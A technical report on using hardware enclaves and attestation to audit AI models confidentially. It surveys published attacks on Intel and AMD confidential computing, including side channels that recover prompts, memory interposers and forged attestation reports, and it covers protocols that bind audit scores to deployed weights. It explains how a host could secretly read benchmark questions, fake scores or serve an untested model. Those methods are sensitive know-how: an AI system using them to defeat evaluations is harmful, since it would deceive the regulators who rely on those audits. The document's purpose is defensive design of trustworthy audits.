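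Anthropic published a research design for confidential inference in 2025. It aims to protect the model's weights as well as users' data, so it comes closer to what an audit needs.

### What a regulator could copy

The automatic check would be the easiest part of PCC to copy, and probably the most useful. Participants in the 2024 rehearsal found the security checks too technical, whereas PCC serves hundreds of millions of people who never see its checks. An evaluator's software could hold the prompts and send them only to a machine that passes. An iPhone accepts software releases from Apple's log that its user has never heard of, but the evaluator's software should accept only the version that both sides approved for that audit.

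A regulator could also publish its audit software with a small open model and pay people to attack it before any developer loads real weights. Sentry's discovery shows why this could help, because its researcher needed no access to Apple's data centres. The expense is most worthwhile if many audits will reuse the program.

Apple's arrangement with Google also sets a useful precedent. In the Gemini trials, Google vouched for its own machine, whereas Apple got Google to provide an inspectable host and a second source of trust. Evaluators should ask for the same terms. A small nonprofit evaluator is a far less important customer than Apple, but the engineering now exists, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the advances will benefit all Google Cloud customers.

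In both Apple's and Google's systems, servers check one another's attestations before they share data. If audits of models too large for one server used this technique, an evaluator could verify the first machine and rely on its software to verify the rest.

### What would have to change

Apple alone approves PCC's software, which makes sense because users have no software of their own to protect. In an audit, both sides would have to approve each version before it ran, rather than inspect it up to 90 days later.

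Non-targetability is harder to transfer to an audit, because there is one evaluator and perhaps one machine, so the host knows where the prompts are going. Breaking that machine exposes every prompt, compared with 0.1% in the example above. Picking one of several servers at the last moment, as in the British-Norwegian swap, would at least force a cheating host to compromise most of them.

Spreading work across many servers also does not protect the weights, because every server that runs the model needs them. If each of 1,000 servers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken into, the chance of losing the model would be almost 10%. Spreading the work can therefore make a service safer for each user while increasing the risk to the model's owner. Apple now runs its models in another company's data centres, which no developer had done in the published audit trials. But Google helped to build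 those models, so this is weak evidence that a developer would trust an unrelated company's data centre with its secrets.

An evaluator could also use PCC to audit a model while hidden among ordinary users. Dittmar and colleagues came close to doing this when they put thousands of public benchmark questions to Apple's closed model through PCC. Apple couldn't read the questions if its guarantees held. With the prompting method Apple had used in 2024, the model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported. The researchers thought differences in setup were the most likely cause, but they couldn't rule out that Apple was serving a slightly different model from the one it had tested.

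An evaluator could do the same with secret questions on any service built this way, and the developer could not easily treat the test differently from normal use. Usage limits would make this harder. Apple allowed about 1,000 requests a day per long-lived token and sometimes blocked a token for a month or more, so the researchers had to collect tokens from several devices. A regulator could require developers to issue enough anonymous tokens for testing. The evaluator could still do only what ordinary customers can do, because anyone who asked for the model's activations or a version without safety training would no longer look like a customer.

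## Attacks by whoever controls the host's software

Apple decided not to rely on the enclave alone to keep out a hostile host, and published attacks support that decision. In 2026, researchers published six ways for a host to attack AMD's confidential virtual machines and one way to read an AI model's prompts from Intel's, all without opening the server.

Some of these attacks exploit chip makers' mistakes, which they acknowledge and patch. Others work because the enclave and the host share a processor. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent those, so an evaluator waiting for a patch may never get one.

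### The record of SGX

The attacks on Intel's older SGX show how this kind of attack developed.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What leaked | Chips | Intel's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software running on the machine | Enclave memory, including attestation keys | Core chips from about 2015 on | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Control of the operating system | Encryption keys | Core chips from 2015 on, some Xeons | Updates that lock the voltage setting |
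| SGAxe (2020) | Software running on the machine | Attestation keys | Several Core and Xeon generations | Microcode update and new attestation keys |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Administrator's rights | Enclave data, including the key that protects attestation keys | Ice Lake and some later chips | Microcode and SGX software updates |
| Downfall (2023) | Software sharing a processor core | Data from other programs and from enclaves | Core and Xeon chips from 2015 to about 2021 | Microcode update that slowed some programs |

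Foreshadow, SGAxe and Downfall exploited speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether the work is needed or permitted. The processor discards unwanted results, but traces stay in its internal storage, and an attacker can read secrets from them. ÆPIC Leak was simpler, because reading certain control registers returned leftover data directly. Plundervolt lowered the voltage until the processor made errors, which can reveal the key if they occur during encryption.

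Losing an attestation key is worse than losing one enclave's secrets, because whoever holds the key can forge reports and collect secrets from everyone who trusts those reports. Foreshadow and SGAxe extracted attestation keys directly, and ÆPIC Leak extracted the key needed to decrypt them. Intel responded by fixing the leak and issuing new keys to patched machines, which works only if verifiers stop accepting the old keys.

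This history still matters for audits because an SGX enclave signs the attestation reports on a machine with Intel TDX. A new leak from SGX could let someone forge reports for confidential virtual machines too.

### Six attacks on AMD's confidential virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a virtual machine's memory and records the owner of each page in a table. A small co-processor on the chip, the Platform Security Processor, fills in the table when the server starts. It also launches virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. Four of the six attacks interfere with the connection between this co-processor and main memory.

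**Fabricked** requires control of the hypervisor and of the UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer. AMD doesn't trust either, but it lets the UEFI set some of the routes that data takes inside the chip. The attack diverts the co-processor's writes so that they never reach memory (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, *FABRICKED*). This leaves the ownership table uninitialized, so the hypervisor can read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reported a 100% success rate.

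**BREAKFAST** requires control of only the hypervisor. The co-processor has the highest privileges on the chip and does certain jobs at the hypervisor's request. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde made it write values they chose into the chip's settings, apparently during one of these jobs. This let them switch off part of the memory protection in 1 to 25 milliseconds, without knowing anything about the virtual machine under attack.

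***Staleus*** (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) also requires control of only the hypervisor. Processors keep recent data in fast local stores called caches, and the chip normally ensures that every component sees the latest version. *Staleus* turned off this safeguard for the co-processor, which then worked from out-of-date records. The host could use the mismatch to forge the record that contains a virtual machine's measurement and settings.

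**Mior** sends the co-processor's reads and writes to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The researchers believe that the co-processor reads its values back to check them, and the card can return the expected values. The real table stays partly uninitialized. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

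All four can turn on debug mode in a virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it. The hypervisor can then use the co-processor to decrypt that machine's memory at any time.

Whoever controls the host's software can also make a real AMD chip sign a false report. In one test, the Mior team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. An evaluator's software could check the nonce, the certificates and the measurement correctly and still send the prompts to the wrong program. A list of approved processors doesn't prevent this, because the false report comes from a processor on the list.

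**StackWarp** lets the host change a virtual machine's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its working data and where to continue after finishing a task. The attacker's code has to run on the same physical core as the virtual machine, using the feature that lets one core run two threads at once. CISPA, the German research centre whose staff found the flaw, lists attacks on password logins, administrator rights and RSA keys. In an audit, a host could use StackWarp to steal the prompts or change the score.

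**Skyfall** exploits data that a processor leaves in its cache when a virtual machine fails to start. A hypervisor can deliberately cause that failure and recover some of the data through a timing flaw. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but they had modified the virtual machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to catch that moment by advancing the machine in tiny steps. Keys that protect an evaluator's connection could be exposed the same way.

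| Attack and publication date | What the host must control | Chips | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Fixes for some server chips in June and July 2025, and for embedded chips from October |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and UEFI | EPYC server chips | Fixed |
| BREAKFAST, May 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as a flaw, with a security advisory |
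| Staleus, August 2026 | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Accepted as a flaw, with a security advisory |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, UEFI and an attached device such as a graphics card | Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware dated 12 August, with the update for server makers planned for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | EPYC server chips | Microcode dated 12 August, with the update for server makers planned for November |

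The StackWarp dates, from AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, show that a fix can arrive months before the public hears of a flaw. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a similar delay. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in September 2025 and agreed to wait until the following May before disclosing it publicly. Mior and Skyfall show the opposite problem, because AMD had fixes before publication but server makers still had to receive the platform firmware and pass it on to their customers.

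Each of these faults has its own fix, but the first four are closely related. Giersfeld and colleagues describe a class of attacks that corrupt the connections inside the chip. Fabricked and Mior corrupted the same ownership table during start-up, as did RMPocalypse, an earlier attack from 2025. The fix for Fabricked doesn't address Mior, so patching one route at a time is unlikely to be enough. Giersfeld and colleagues recommend changing the design as well, for example so that the co-processor doesn't use its full privileges for a routine task that doesn't need them.

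The lack of a matching list for Intel isn't good evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also considered Intel's chips but found them infeasible to analyse because Intel's checks on these internal connections are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published much more of its start-up code, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

### Reading the prompts on an Intel machine

On Intel's machines, a host can learn an evaluator's prompts without decrypting any memory. In *TDXRay*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts by watching which parts of memory a virtual machine used while it prepared the prompts for a language model.

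A model works with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces and looks up the number for each piece. The tokenizer for Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries, spread over 2,175 pages of memory. Each entry stays in the same place while the program runs, so someone who knows where each one is stored can work out the text by watching which places the tokenizer reads.

TDX hides the contents of memory, but the hypervisor still manages the pages. It can make a page temporarily unavailable, and the processor then notifies it when the virtual machine tries to use that page. This tells the host where the virtual machine is accessing memory, to within 4,096 bytes. The host and the virtual machine also share the processor's cache, and small differences in how the cache responds let the host narrow the location to 64 bytes.

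The tokenizer sorts its entries into thousands of short lists by a public rule, which helps remove the remaining doubt. In an example from the paper, a search for "Hello" goes to list 2,813, passes the entry for "PAINT" and stops at "Hello". The host sees two visits, knows which list contains both entries, and concludes that the search ended at the second entry.

Hornetz and colleagues tested this on small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. First they tried to recover 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset. The virtual machine processed each question once, and another language model then picked the question out of the recovered fragments. They scored the result as

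similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed) ÷ (length of the longer text)

so one wrong character in a 50-character question gives 98%. In the second test, they looked for particular details in 500 invented customer profiles, using the raw fragments without any help from a language model.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of the questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
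| Questions below 50% similarity, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

At these rates, a developer could read well over half of a secret benchmark word for word and understand most of the rest, which would be enough to train on the questions or recognize them in a later test.

GPU confidential mode doesn't protect tokenization, which normally runs on the main processor before the GPU receives anything. Model size makes little difference for the same reason. Hornetz and colleagues also expect the model's answers to leak when the program converts output tokens back into text, but they didn't test this.

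The researchers used a virtual machine with a single processor core, and their attack relied on the layout of one program, llama.cpp. A busy server that handles many prompts at once would probably produce a record that is harder to interpret. They ran the attack on a recent Xeon but found the underlying leaks on all three generations of Xeon that they examined, so switching to a different current Intel server would not obviously prevent the attack. Switching to AMD would not obviously prevent it either, because AMD's threat model also leaves out a hypervisor that watches which pages a virtual machine uses.

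### What TDXRay means for an audit

The attacker needs to know the tokenizer's vocabulary. Hornetz and colleagues note that a completely private vocabulary would stop the attack as they present it. This could protect an audit hosted in a neutral company's cloud, but not one hosted by the developer, who wrote the vocabulary.

The attacker also has to find where the virtual machine has put each page of the tokenizer's table. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending about 4,000 prompts of their own and watching the result, which took roughly six hours. An ordinary AI service accepts prompts from anyone, whereas an audit enclave should accept them only from the evaluator. That makes the attack harder, but there are ways around it:

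- The developer's inference code could process known text inside the enclave and call it a warm-up.
- The evaluator could run a public benchmark, or dummy prompts that the host has seen, before the secret ones.
- The host might treat the unknown pages as a cipher and solve it from the patterns of ordinary English. Nobody has shown that this works, but a large benchmark would provide plenty of text.

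Restarting the model server after any run on known text would defeat the first two attacks, because the map is useful only until the program stops. The evaluator would have to ensure that no further warm-up followed the restart.

AVERI's test of Gemini met several of the conditions for this attack. Google ran the host, the machine used TDX, and Google knew Gemini's vocabulary. There is no sign that Google tried such an attack, and one would have to be designed specifically for its model server. But the assurance that Google could not see the prompts depended on nobody at Google using this method. Several of the TDXRay researchers work at Google, and the team warned Google and other companies in November 2025, nine months before the Gemini trials were announced.

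The best-tested defence is a data-oblivious tokenizer, whose lookups all produce the same kind of memory access pattern, whatever the word. Hornetz and colleagues stored the whole Llama 3.2 vocabulary in a data-oblivious table. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, depending on how much space each entry had, but still only microseconds.

This would add little time to an audit. If a benchmark has 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens, and the tokenizer makes ten lookups per token at 10 microseconds each, the lookups would take 10 seconds in total. Storing entries in a fixed space cuts off the longest ones. With 8 bytes per entry, the table lacked a tenth of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text, but with 32 bytes it lacked only about 1 in 55,000. The evaluator should choose enough space for every entry, since a missing one could change how text is split into tokens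 and slightly change the model's answers.

The evaluator could also avoid the lookup by using its own computer to tokenize the prompts and convert the answers back to text, so that it sends only encrypted numbers into the enclave. The developer would have to hand over its tokenizer, which is usually a much smaller concession than handing over weights. This wouldn't work if a program inside the enclave needed to read the text, for example to grade the answers.

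Neither method hides the length of a prompt, so the evaluator may want to pad the prompts to a standard length. A monitor inside the virtual machine could also check for the unusual number of page faults that the attack causes, which Hornetz and colleagues proposed but did not test. A permanent fix would need new hardware that keeps the host's and the enclave's cache entries from affecting each other.

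### Can the host get the weights?

A regulator that hosts an audit is more likely to be interested in the weights than in its own prompts. HyperTheft, an attack published in 2024, showed that a host can learn about a neural network's weights from encrypted memory without decrypting it.

HyperTheft relies on the fact that AMD's chips encrypt a value the same way each time it is written to the same address. If the encrypted contents of an address change and then change back, whoever controls the host can tell that the original value has returned, even without being able to read it. HyperTheft collected many such patterns while a neural network was running and used another network to estimate weights that would behave similarly. The target networks were far smaller than a frontier model, and the estimated weights were not an exact copy.

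Chip makers have partly closed this channel. Intel TDX returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read private memory. AMD offers optional ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. A developer whose weights will run on someone else's AMD server should require it, though Mior succeeded with it enabled.

HyperTheft is less relevant when a GPU runs in confidential mode, because the weights and most of the calculations stay in the GPU's own protected memory. The danger would increase if an audit kept part of a large model in the main processor's memory to save space on the GPU.

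Researchers have also attacked GPU memory with Rowhammer, a technique that reads the same rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Flipped bits could damage a model and spoil its test results. Rowhammer has worked on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory, but the GPUs that large audits use, such as the H100 and B200, have a different type called HBM. In the first demonstration on an NVIDIA card, in 2025, researchers flipped bits in a GDDR6 workstation card but not in an A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM. These results don't show that Rowhammer works on HBM, though they don't rule it out.

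### "Outside the threat model"

A threat model is a maker's list of the attacks its product should resist. AMD's threat model includes a malicious hypervisor and malicious UEFI, so AMD accepted that attacks such as BREAKFAST and Staleus exploit flaws in SEV-SNP. Intel's threat model excludes side channels of the kind TDXRay uses, and Intel holds software developers responsible for them.

AMD gives similar advice. Its *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025), a reply to another side-channel attack, recommends that programs not let secrets affect their memory use or sequence of steps. When researchers extracted parts of encryption keys by measuring a processor's power use, AMD called this another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and pointed to a supported configuration of SEV-SNP.

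The makers have a reasonable case, because sharing caches and letting the host manage memory do much to keep cloud computing cheap, and removing every trace of a program's activity would be slow and expensive. Their advice is also practical for encryption software, which specialists have written this way for years.

Preventing such leaks is much less practical for AI software. A model server contains a tokenizer, a web interface and many other parts written for speed, and Hornetz and colleagues point out that developers lack good general tools for finding the leaks. The exclusion also covers what customers are paying to prevent, the host learning their data. It describes the product accurately but gives an evaluator no reason to ignore the attack.

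Makers don't always treat these limits as final. Running a virtual machine one instruction at a time makes side channels easier to read, so Intel added a defence against hosts that do this. Researchers bypassed it, and then bypassed its replacement, although the second bypass took about 3.7 milliseconds per step, a delay that was easy to notice. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released protections in December 2025 against an attack that it considered out of scope because it required physical access.

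An audit is easier to protect than a general cloud service because it needs little software on the main processor. That software decrypts the prompts, tokenizes them, passes them to the GPU and handles the answers. The evaluator can have a specialist check each step for memory patterns that depend on the text, and run any step that fails the check on the evaluator's own computer. The evaluator can also refuse a machine whose attestation shows that two threads may share a core, a condition the StackWarp attack required.

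A grading program that compares each answer with a stored answer key and stops at the first difference could reveal part of the key through its running time. If the evaluator grades the answers on its own computers, as AVERI did, the key never enters the enclave.

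## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

A host who can open the server can fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module, then read or interfere with the data passing between them. In the year to September 2026, researchers published four attacks of this kind on Intel's and AMD's enclaves. All four exploit the way server chips encrypt memory, which no software update can change.

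### What the chips stopped checking

Intel first put SGX into personal computers, partly to stop users from extracting copyrighted video, as Goodin explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). Those chips protected at most a few hundred megabytes of memory, which was little enough for them to encrypt the same data differently each time. According to Chuang and colleagues, they could also detect when someone had altered the memory or put back an old copy.

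Servers need to protect up to a terabyte of memory, and doing all this at that scale would slow them badly. Chipmakers therefore dropped those checks and switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a grading program keeps the correct answer to the current question at one fixed address. The host has fitted an interposer and recognizes the first two questions because they come from a public benchmark.

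| Question | Correct answer | What the host sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (public) | A | 7F |
| 2 (public) | C | 19 |
| 3 (secret) | C | 19 |
| 4 (secret) | A | 7F |

The host can't decrypt anything, but it knows that the ciphertext 19 meant C in question 2, so when 19 appears again in question 3, that answer must also be C. Real chips encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so the ciphertext repeats only if all 16 bytes do.

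Server chips also can't verify freshness, which means that the data they read is the latest version. Suppose the program counts a model's dangerous answers, and the count goes from 3 to 4. If the host stops the 4 from reaching memory, the program later reads back the encrypted 3. The old value decrypts correctly, so the program continues counting from 3 and the final report undercounts the dangerous answers.

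Hiding the ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't help here, because an interposer reads it from the wires.

### A falling price

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | What the interposer does | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Reads | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | About $50 | DDR4 | Redirects data | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Reads | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's attestation |
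| DDRop, September 2026 | Under $200 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Each attack needs access to the motherboard and control of the host's software. The host of an audit has both.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. A frontier developer or a government could already afford $170,000, so the lower price matters mainly because a single technician could now build the equipment without anyone else's approval.

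The WireTap attack recovered an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that anyone with the key could pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware.

**Battering RAM** is an attack developed by a team at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for the team's previous memory attack, BadRAM. Battering RAM uses a new board that behaves normally until someone flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven reports that the attack leaves no trace.

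Both attacks work only on DDR4, an older type of memory, so for about a month an evaluator could avoid attacks of this kind by choosing a newer server.

### TEE.fail and the stolen signing key

The WireTap team's next attack, TEE.fail, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The physical part takes about three minutes, according to Goodin, and one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase. The attacker can remove the equipment once they have what they need.

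Intel's attestation depends on one small enclave, which holds a key unique to the machine. That key certifies another key, which signs the machine's reports. Chuang and colleagues watched the encrypted memory during a single signing operation and matched repeated ciphertexts, much as the host in the example matched 19 to C. From the matches they worked out the secret key. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted.

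Someone who has the machine's key can certify their own signing keys and put any measurement they like in a report. They can produce the report on any computer, even one with another company's processor.

The researchers then used this to get past NVIDIA's checks. An NVIDIA attestation report doesn't identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU, so the team could present a genuine report from a GPU in somebody else's computer. They tested a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in enclaves. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

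Measured software inside the virtual machine can check the GPU, but that check doesn't help if the processor's report is false, because the report is the evaluator's only evidence that the software is there.

On AMD's newest server chips, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program used an encryption library designed to keep secrets from affecting its timing, the kind of precaution that chip makers recommend against side channels. This didn't stop the attack, because the team could use the interposer to observe the secret data itself in encrypted form.

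Better protection for attestation keys would not solve the problem either. Secret Network, a blockchain service that uses SGX to keep transactions confidential, shares one master key among its machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from an enclave's memory and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. The equivalent in an audit would be the private key that the enclave uses to receive prompts. A host who obtained it could read the evaluator's messages even though the enclave was genuine and running the right program.

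### DDRop and the forged measurement

The TEE.fail equipment only reads memory traffic, and the attacker has to slow the memory down for it to keep up, which someone might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that runs at full speed and drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159 per system when bought for ten systems, excluding labour and research. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first interposer attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

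The team, which included a researcher at Google, demonstrated two main results on TDX:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in plain text and then restored the original settings. The virtual machine carried on as before, and its attestation didn't change.
- **Forging a measurement.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The chip then signed a valid report describing the trusted software, whatever was actually running.

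TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks the debug-mode attack but not the forgery, because in the forgery the attacker tampers with their own virtual machine. DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forged reports only for Intel.

### What a false report does to an audit

A developer who holds a key stolen with TEE.fail could host an audit on an ordinary, unprotected computer and still pass every attestation check the evaluator makes before sending anything.

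| What the evaluator checks | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| The nonce is the one it sent | The developer signs a new report that includes it |
| The certificates lead back to Intel | The stolen key has a genuine Intel certificate |
| The firmware is recent | The key came from a fully updated machine |
| The measurement is the agreed one | The developer can write any value in the report |
| The GPU is in confidential mode | The report comes from a real GPU in another computer |

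The evaluator's software then encrypts the secret tests for the supposed enclave. The private key is on the developer's computer, so the developer can read them all.

A regulator that hosts the machine could use the same deception to get the developer's weights. An interposer on the processor's memory can't read weights inside the GPU, but a false report would lead the developer to send the weights to an unprotected machine, where the regulator could read them.

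A developer with a stolen key could also fake the result. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, it could sign the final statement, including the score, without running anything. An evaluator who asks for the full answers, as AVERI did, is somewhat harder to fool because the developer has to produce believable ones, though it could get them from a safer model.

Inspecting the server helps more against DDRop than against TEE.fail. DDRop's board has to be in the machine during the attack, so an evaluator who looks inside and then seals the case has a good chance of catching it. But De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could swap in a modified memory module before the server is delivered. An inspection may find nothing after a TEE.fail attack, because the stolen key still works once the equipment has been removed.

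A list of approved processors blocks reports forged by using TEE.fail on an unapproved machine, but it doesn't block reports forged with DDRop, because those come from the approved machine itself. The list also fails if a developer used TEE.fail on an approved machine of its own.

Confirming where a report came from still leaves the data exposed. Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp's extra protections would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD enclave.

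### "Out of scope" and the guarded data centre

AMD doesn't plan to fix either of the 2025 attacks on its chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) places Battering RAM outside the published threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does the same for TEE.fail. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that physical attacks are out of scope. The affected Intel chips include the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how these chips encrypt memory.

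An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against such attacks would make the machines significantly more expensive to own, and that the company was looking for a better balance. AMD pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre, and NVIDIA also recommended physical controls.

This is a fair answer for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee. Guards, locked racks and cameras make it hard for any of them to open the right server unnoticed, and the cloud company wants to stop them as much as the customer does.

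Customers could easily believe they were getting more protection than this. NVIDIA has said its enclaves protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic described an enclave design as including protection against physical attacks. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organizations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to stop. This is wrong as a description of the products, since their makers exclude that threat, but it is a reasonable account of why many people buy them.

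The makers' answer is much weaker when the host is a party to the audit, because the guards then work for the company they would need to stop. In AVERI's trial, for example, Google could have sent its own staff to open the server. The enclave was still worth having, because an interposer attack requires someone to fit a board, which nobody could explain away as a mistake.

A cloud company with no stake in the audit might still be forced to cooperate with an attacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement as one way an attacker could reach a server. Goodin writes that even strict data-centre rules don't rule out a government ordering a company to attack its own machines, though it is unclear whether a subpoena could require this. A developer therefore has reason to be careful about sending weights to a cloud in the regulator's own country. A foreign institute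 with classified tests has the same reason to be careful about using an American cloud.

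## Tying the audit result to the model in use

Even if nobody breaks into the enclave, a developer could pass the audit with one model and sell another. Trask and colleagues don't describe publishing a hash of the Gemini weights they tested, or any other way for a customer to check that Google's public service runs the same weights. Google loaded uncompressed weights for the test, so if the public service uses a compressed copy, that copy is a different file from the one AVERI tested.

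### Three linked records

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol to close this gap. It has three stages, each of which runs in its own enclave and produces a signed record.

1. **Prepare.** The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which quantizes it, hashes both the original and the copy, and signs the two hashes together. A developer that audits and serves the same file can skip this stage.
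2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the copy, and the auditor sends in the code and tests. The enclave runs the tests, then publishes the score with a hash of the model and a hash of the audit material.
3. **Inference.** The enclave that will serve customers downloads the earlier records and includes them in its own attestation, so users can check them before sending anything. The developer then loads its model. If the hash doesn't match the records, the enclave shuts down. If it matches, every answer comes with a signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

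Here is an example with the hashes shortened to two characters:

| Stage | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Original 3F became copy A9 |
| Audit | Copy A9, tested with audit material 5C, scored 941 out of 1,000 |
| Inference | Model A9, which scored 941, gave this answer to this prompt |

A user can look up the hash A9 in the public log and find the score. If the developer retrains the model, the hash changes to, say, B2. No audit record contains B2, so the inference enclave will not run the retrained model.

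If the model gives an answer that the audit should have ruled out, the user can also use the last record to show a regulator which model gave the answer and what score that model had. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records after an accident to prove that the model driving it at the time had undergone a correct audit.

The paper's pseudocode has a mistake that anyone building the system should correct. According to the text, the audit record covers the score, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. The host carries the enclave's messages, so it could attach a different score to a genuine signature.

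The log should also show when each audit starts. Trask and colleagues cite a study reporting that a leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best. A developer could do the same with enclave audits, and every hash in the published record would still be correct. If the log lists 27 audits and only one score, readers can see that 26 scores are missing.

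Publishing a hash of secret tests carries a small risk too. Someone who suspects which questions the auditor used could hash their guess and see whether it matches. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the tests before the enclave hashes them.

### Proving which weights a service loads

The launch measurement doesn't cover the weights, so Schnabl and colleagues' enclave hashes them after they arrive. Tinfoil (2026) describes another method, which it uses in its hosting service. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, prevents the enclave from reading any weights except the expected ones.

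Modelwrap divides the model's files into 4 KB blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and changing any block changes the root. Tinfoil puts the root in the kernel's command line, which the chip measures at launch. Each time the inference program reads a block from the disk, the kernel checks it against the root and returns an error if it doesn't match. A single check at the start would be weaker, because a malicious host could alter the disk afterwards.

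The hashes are about 0.8% of the model's size. Packaging the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took a little over 13 minutes. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model runs at full speed.

A developer who wants to keep the weights secret can publish just the root hash. Users learn nothing about the weights, but they can check that they are getting the same model every day. If an audit record contains the same root hash, they also know how that model scored in the audit. The audit and the service must use the same hashing scheme, since the hash of a model file and the root hash of a disk image will differ even when the weights are identical.

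Some developers can't serve their model from an enclave because it is spread over too many machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks for this case. The service runs on ordinary hardware and sends the customer hashes of the intermediate results that pass between groups of layers. The customer later picks some of these groups at random, and an enclave recomputes them from the agreed weights. If the service cheated on 1% of the groups, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid the enclave, but the paper cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model.

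Spot checks find cheating only after the customer has used the answer. They also have to tolerate small rounding differences between machines, which lets a dishonest service cheat a little without being detected.

### What the hash has to cover

Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is sound. This can happen, for example, if a developer leaves out the order of the values to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a tiny model consists of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, arranged in a square. The input (1, 0) gives (1, 3) if the program fills in the square row by row, but (1, 2) if it goes column by column. A hash of the four numbers alone is the same for both models.

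An audit result may also not apply to the model in use if the software hashes the weights too early. For example, if it hashes the full-precision weights and then quantizes them while loading, the model that runs isn't the one it hashed. The measured software should therefore include the conversion code and its settings, or the enclave should hash the weights after conversion.

Even a strict hash of the weights leaves out much of what determines an answer:

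- An adapter is a small extra file that changes a model's behavior without altering its main weights.
- A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, and a developer can rewrite it in minutes.
- Filters block some prompts and answers, and tools let the model search the web or run code.
- The length of conversation that the service allows can vary, and Tinfoil notes that a provider might shorten it when traffic is heavy.

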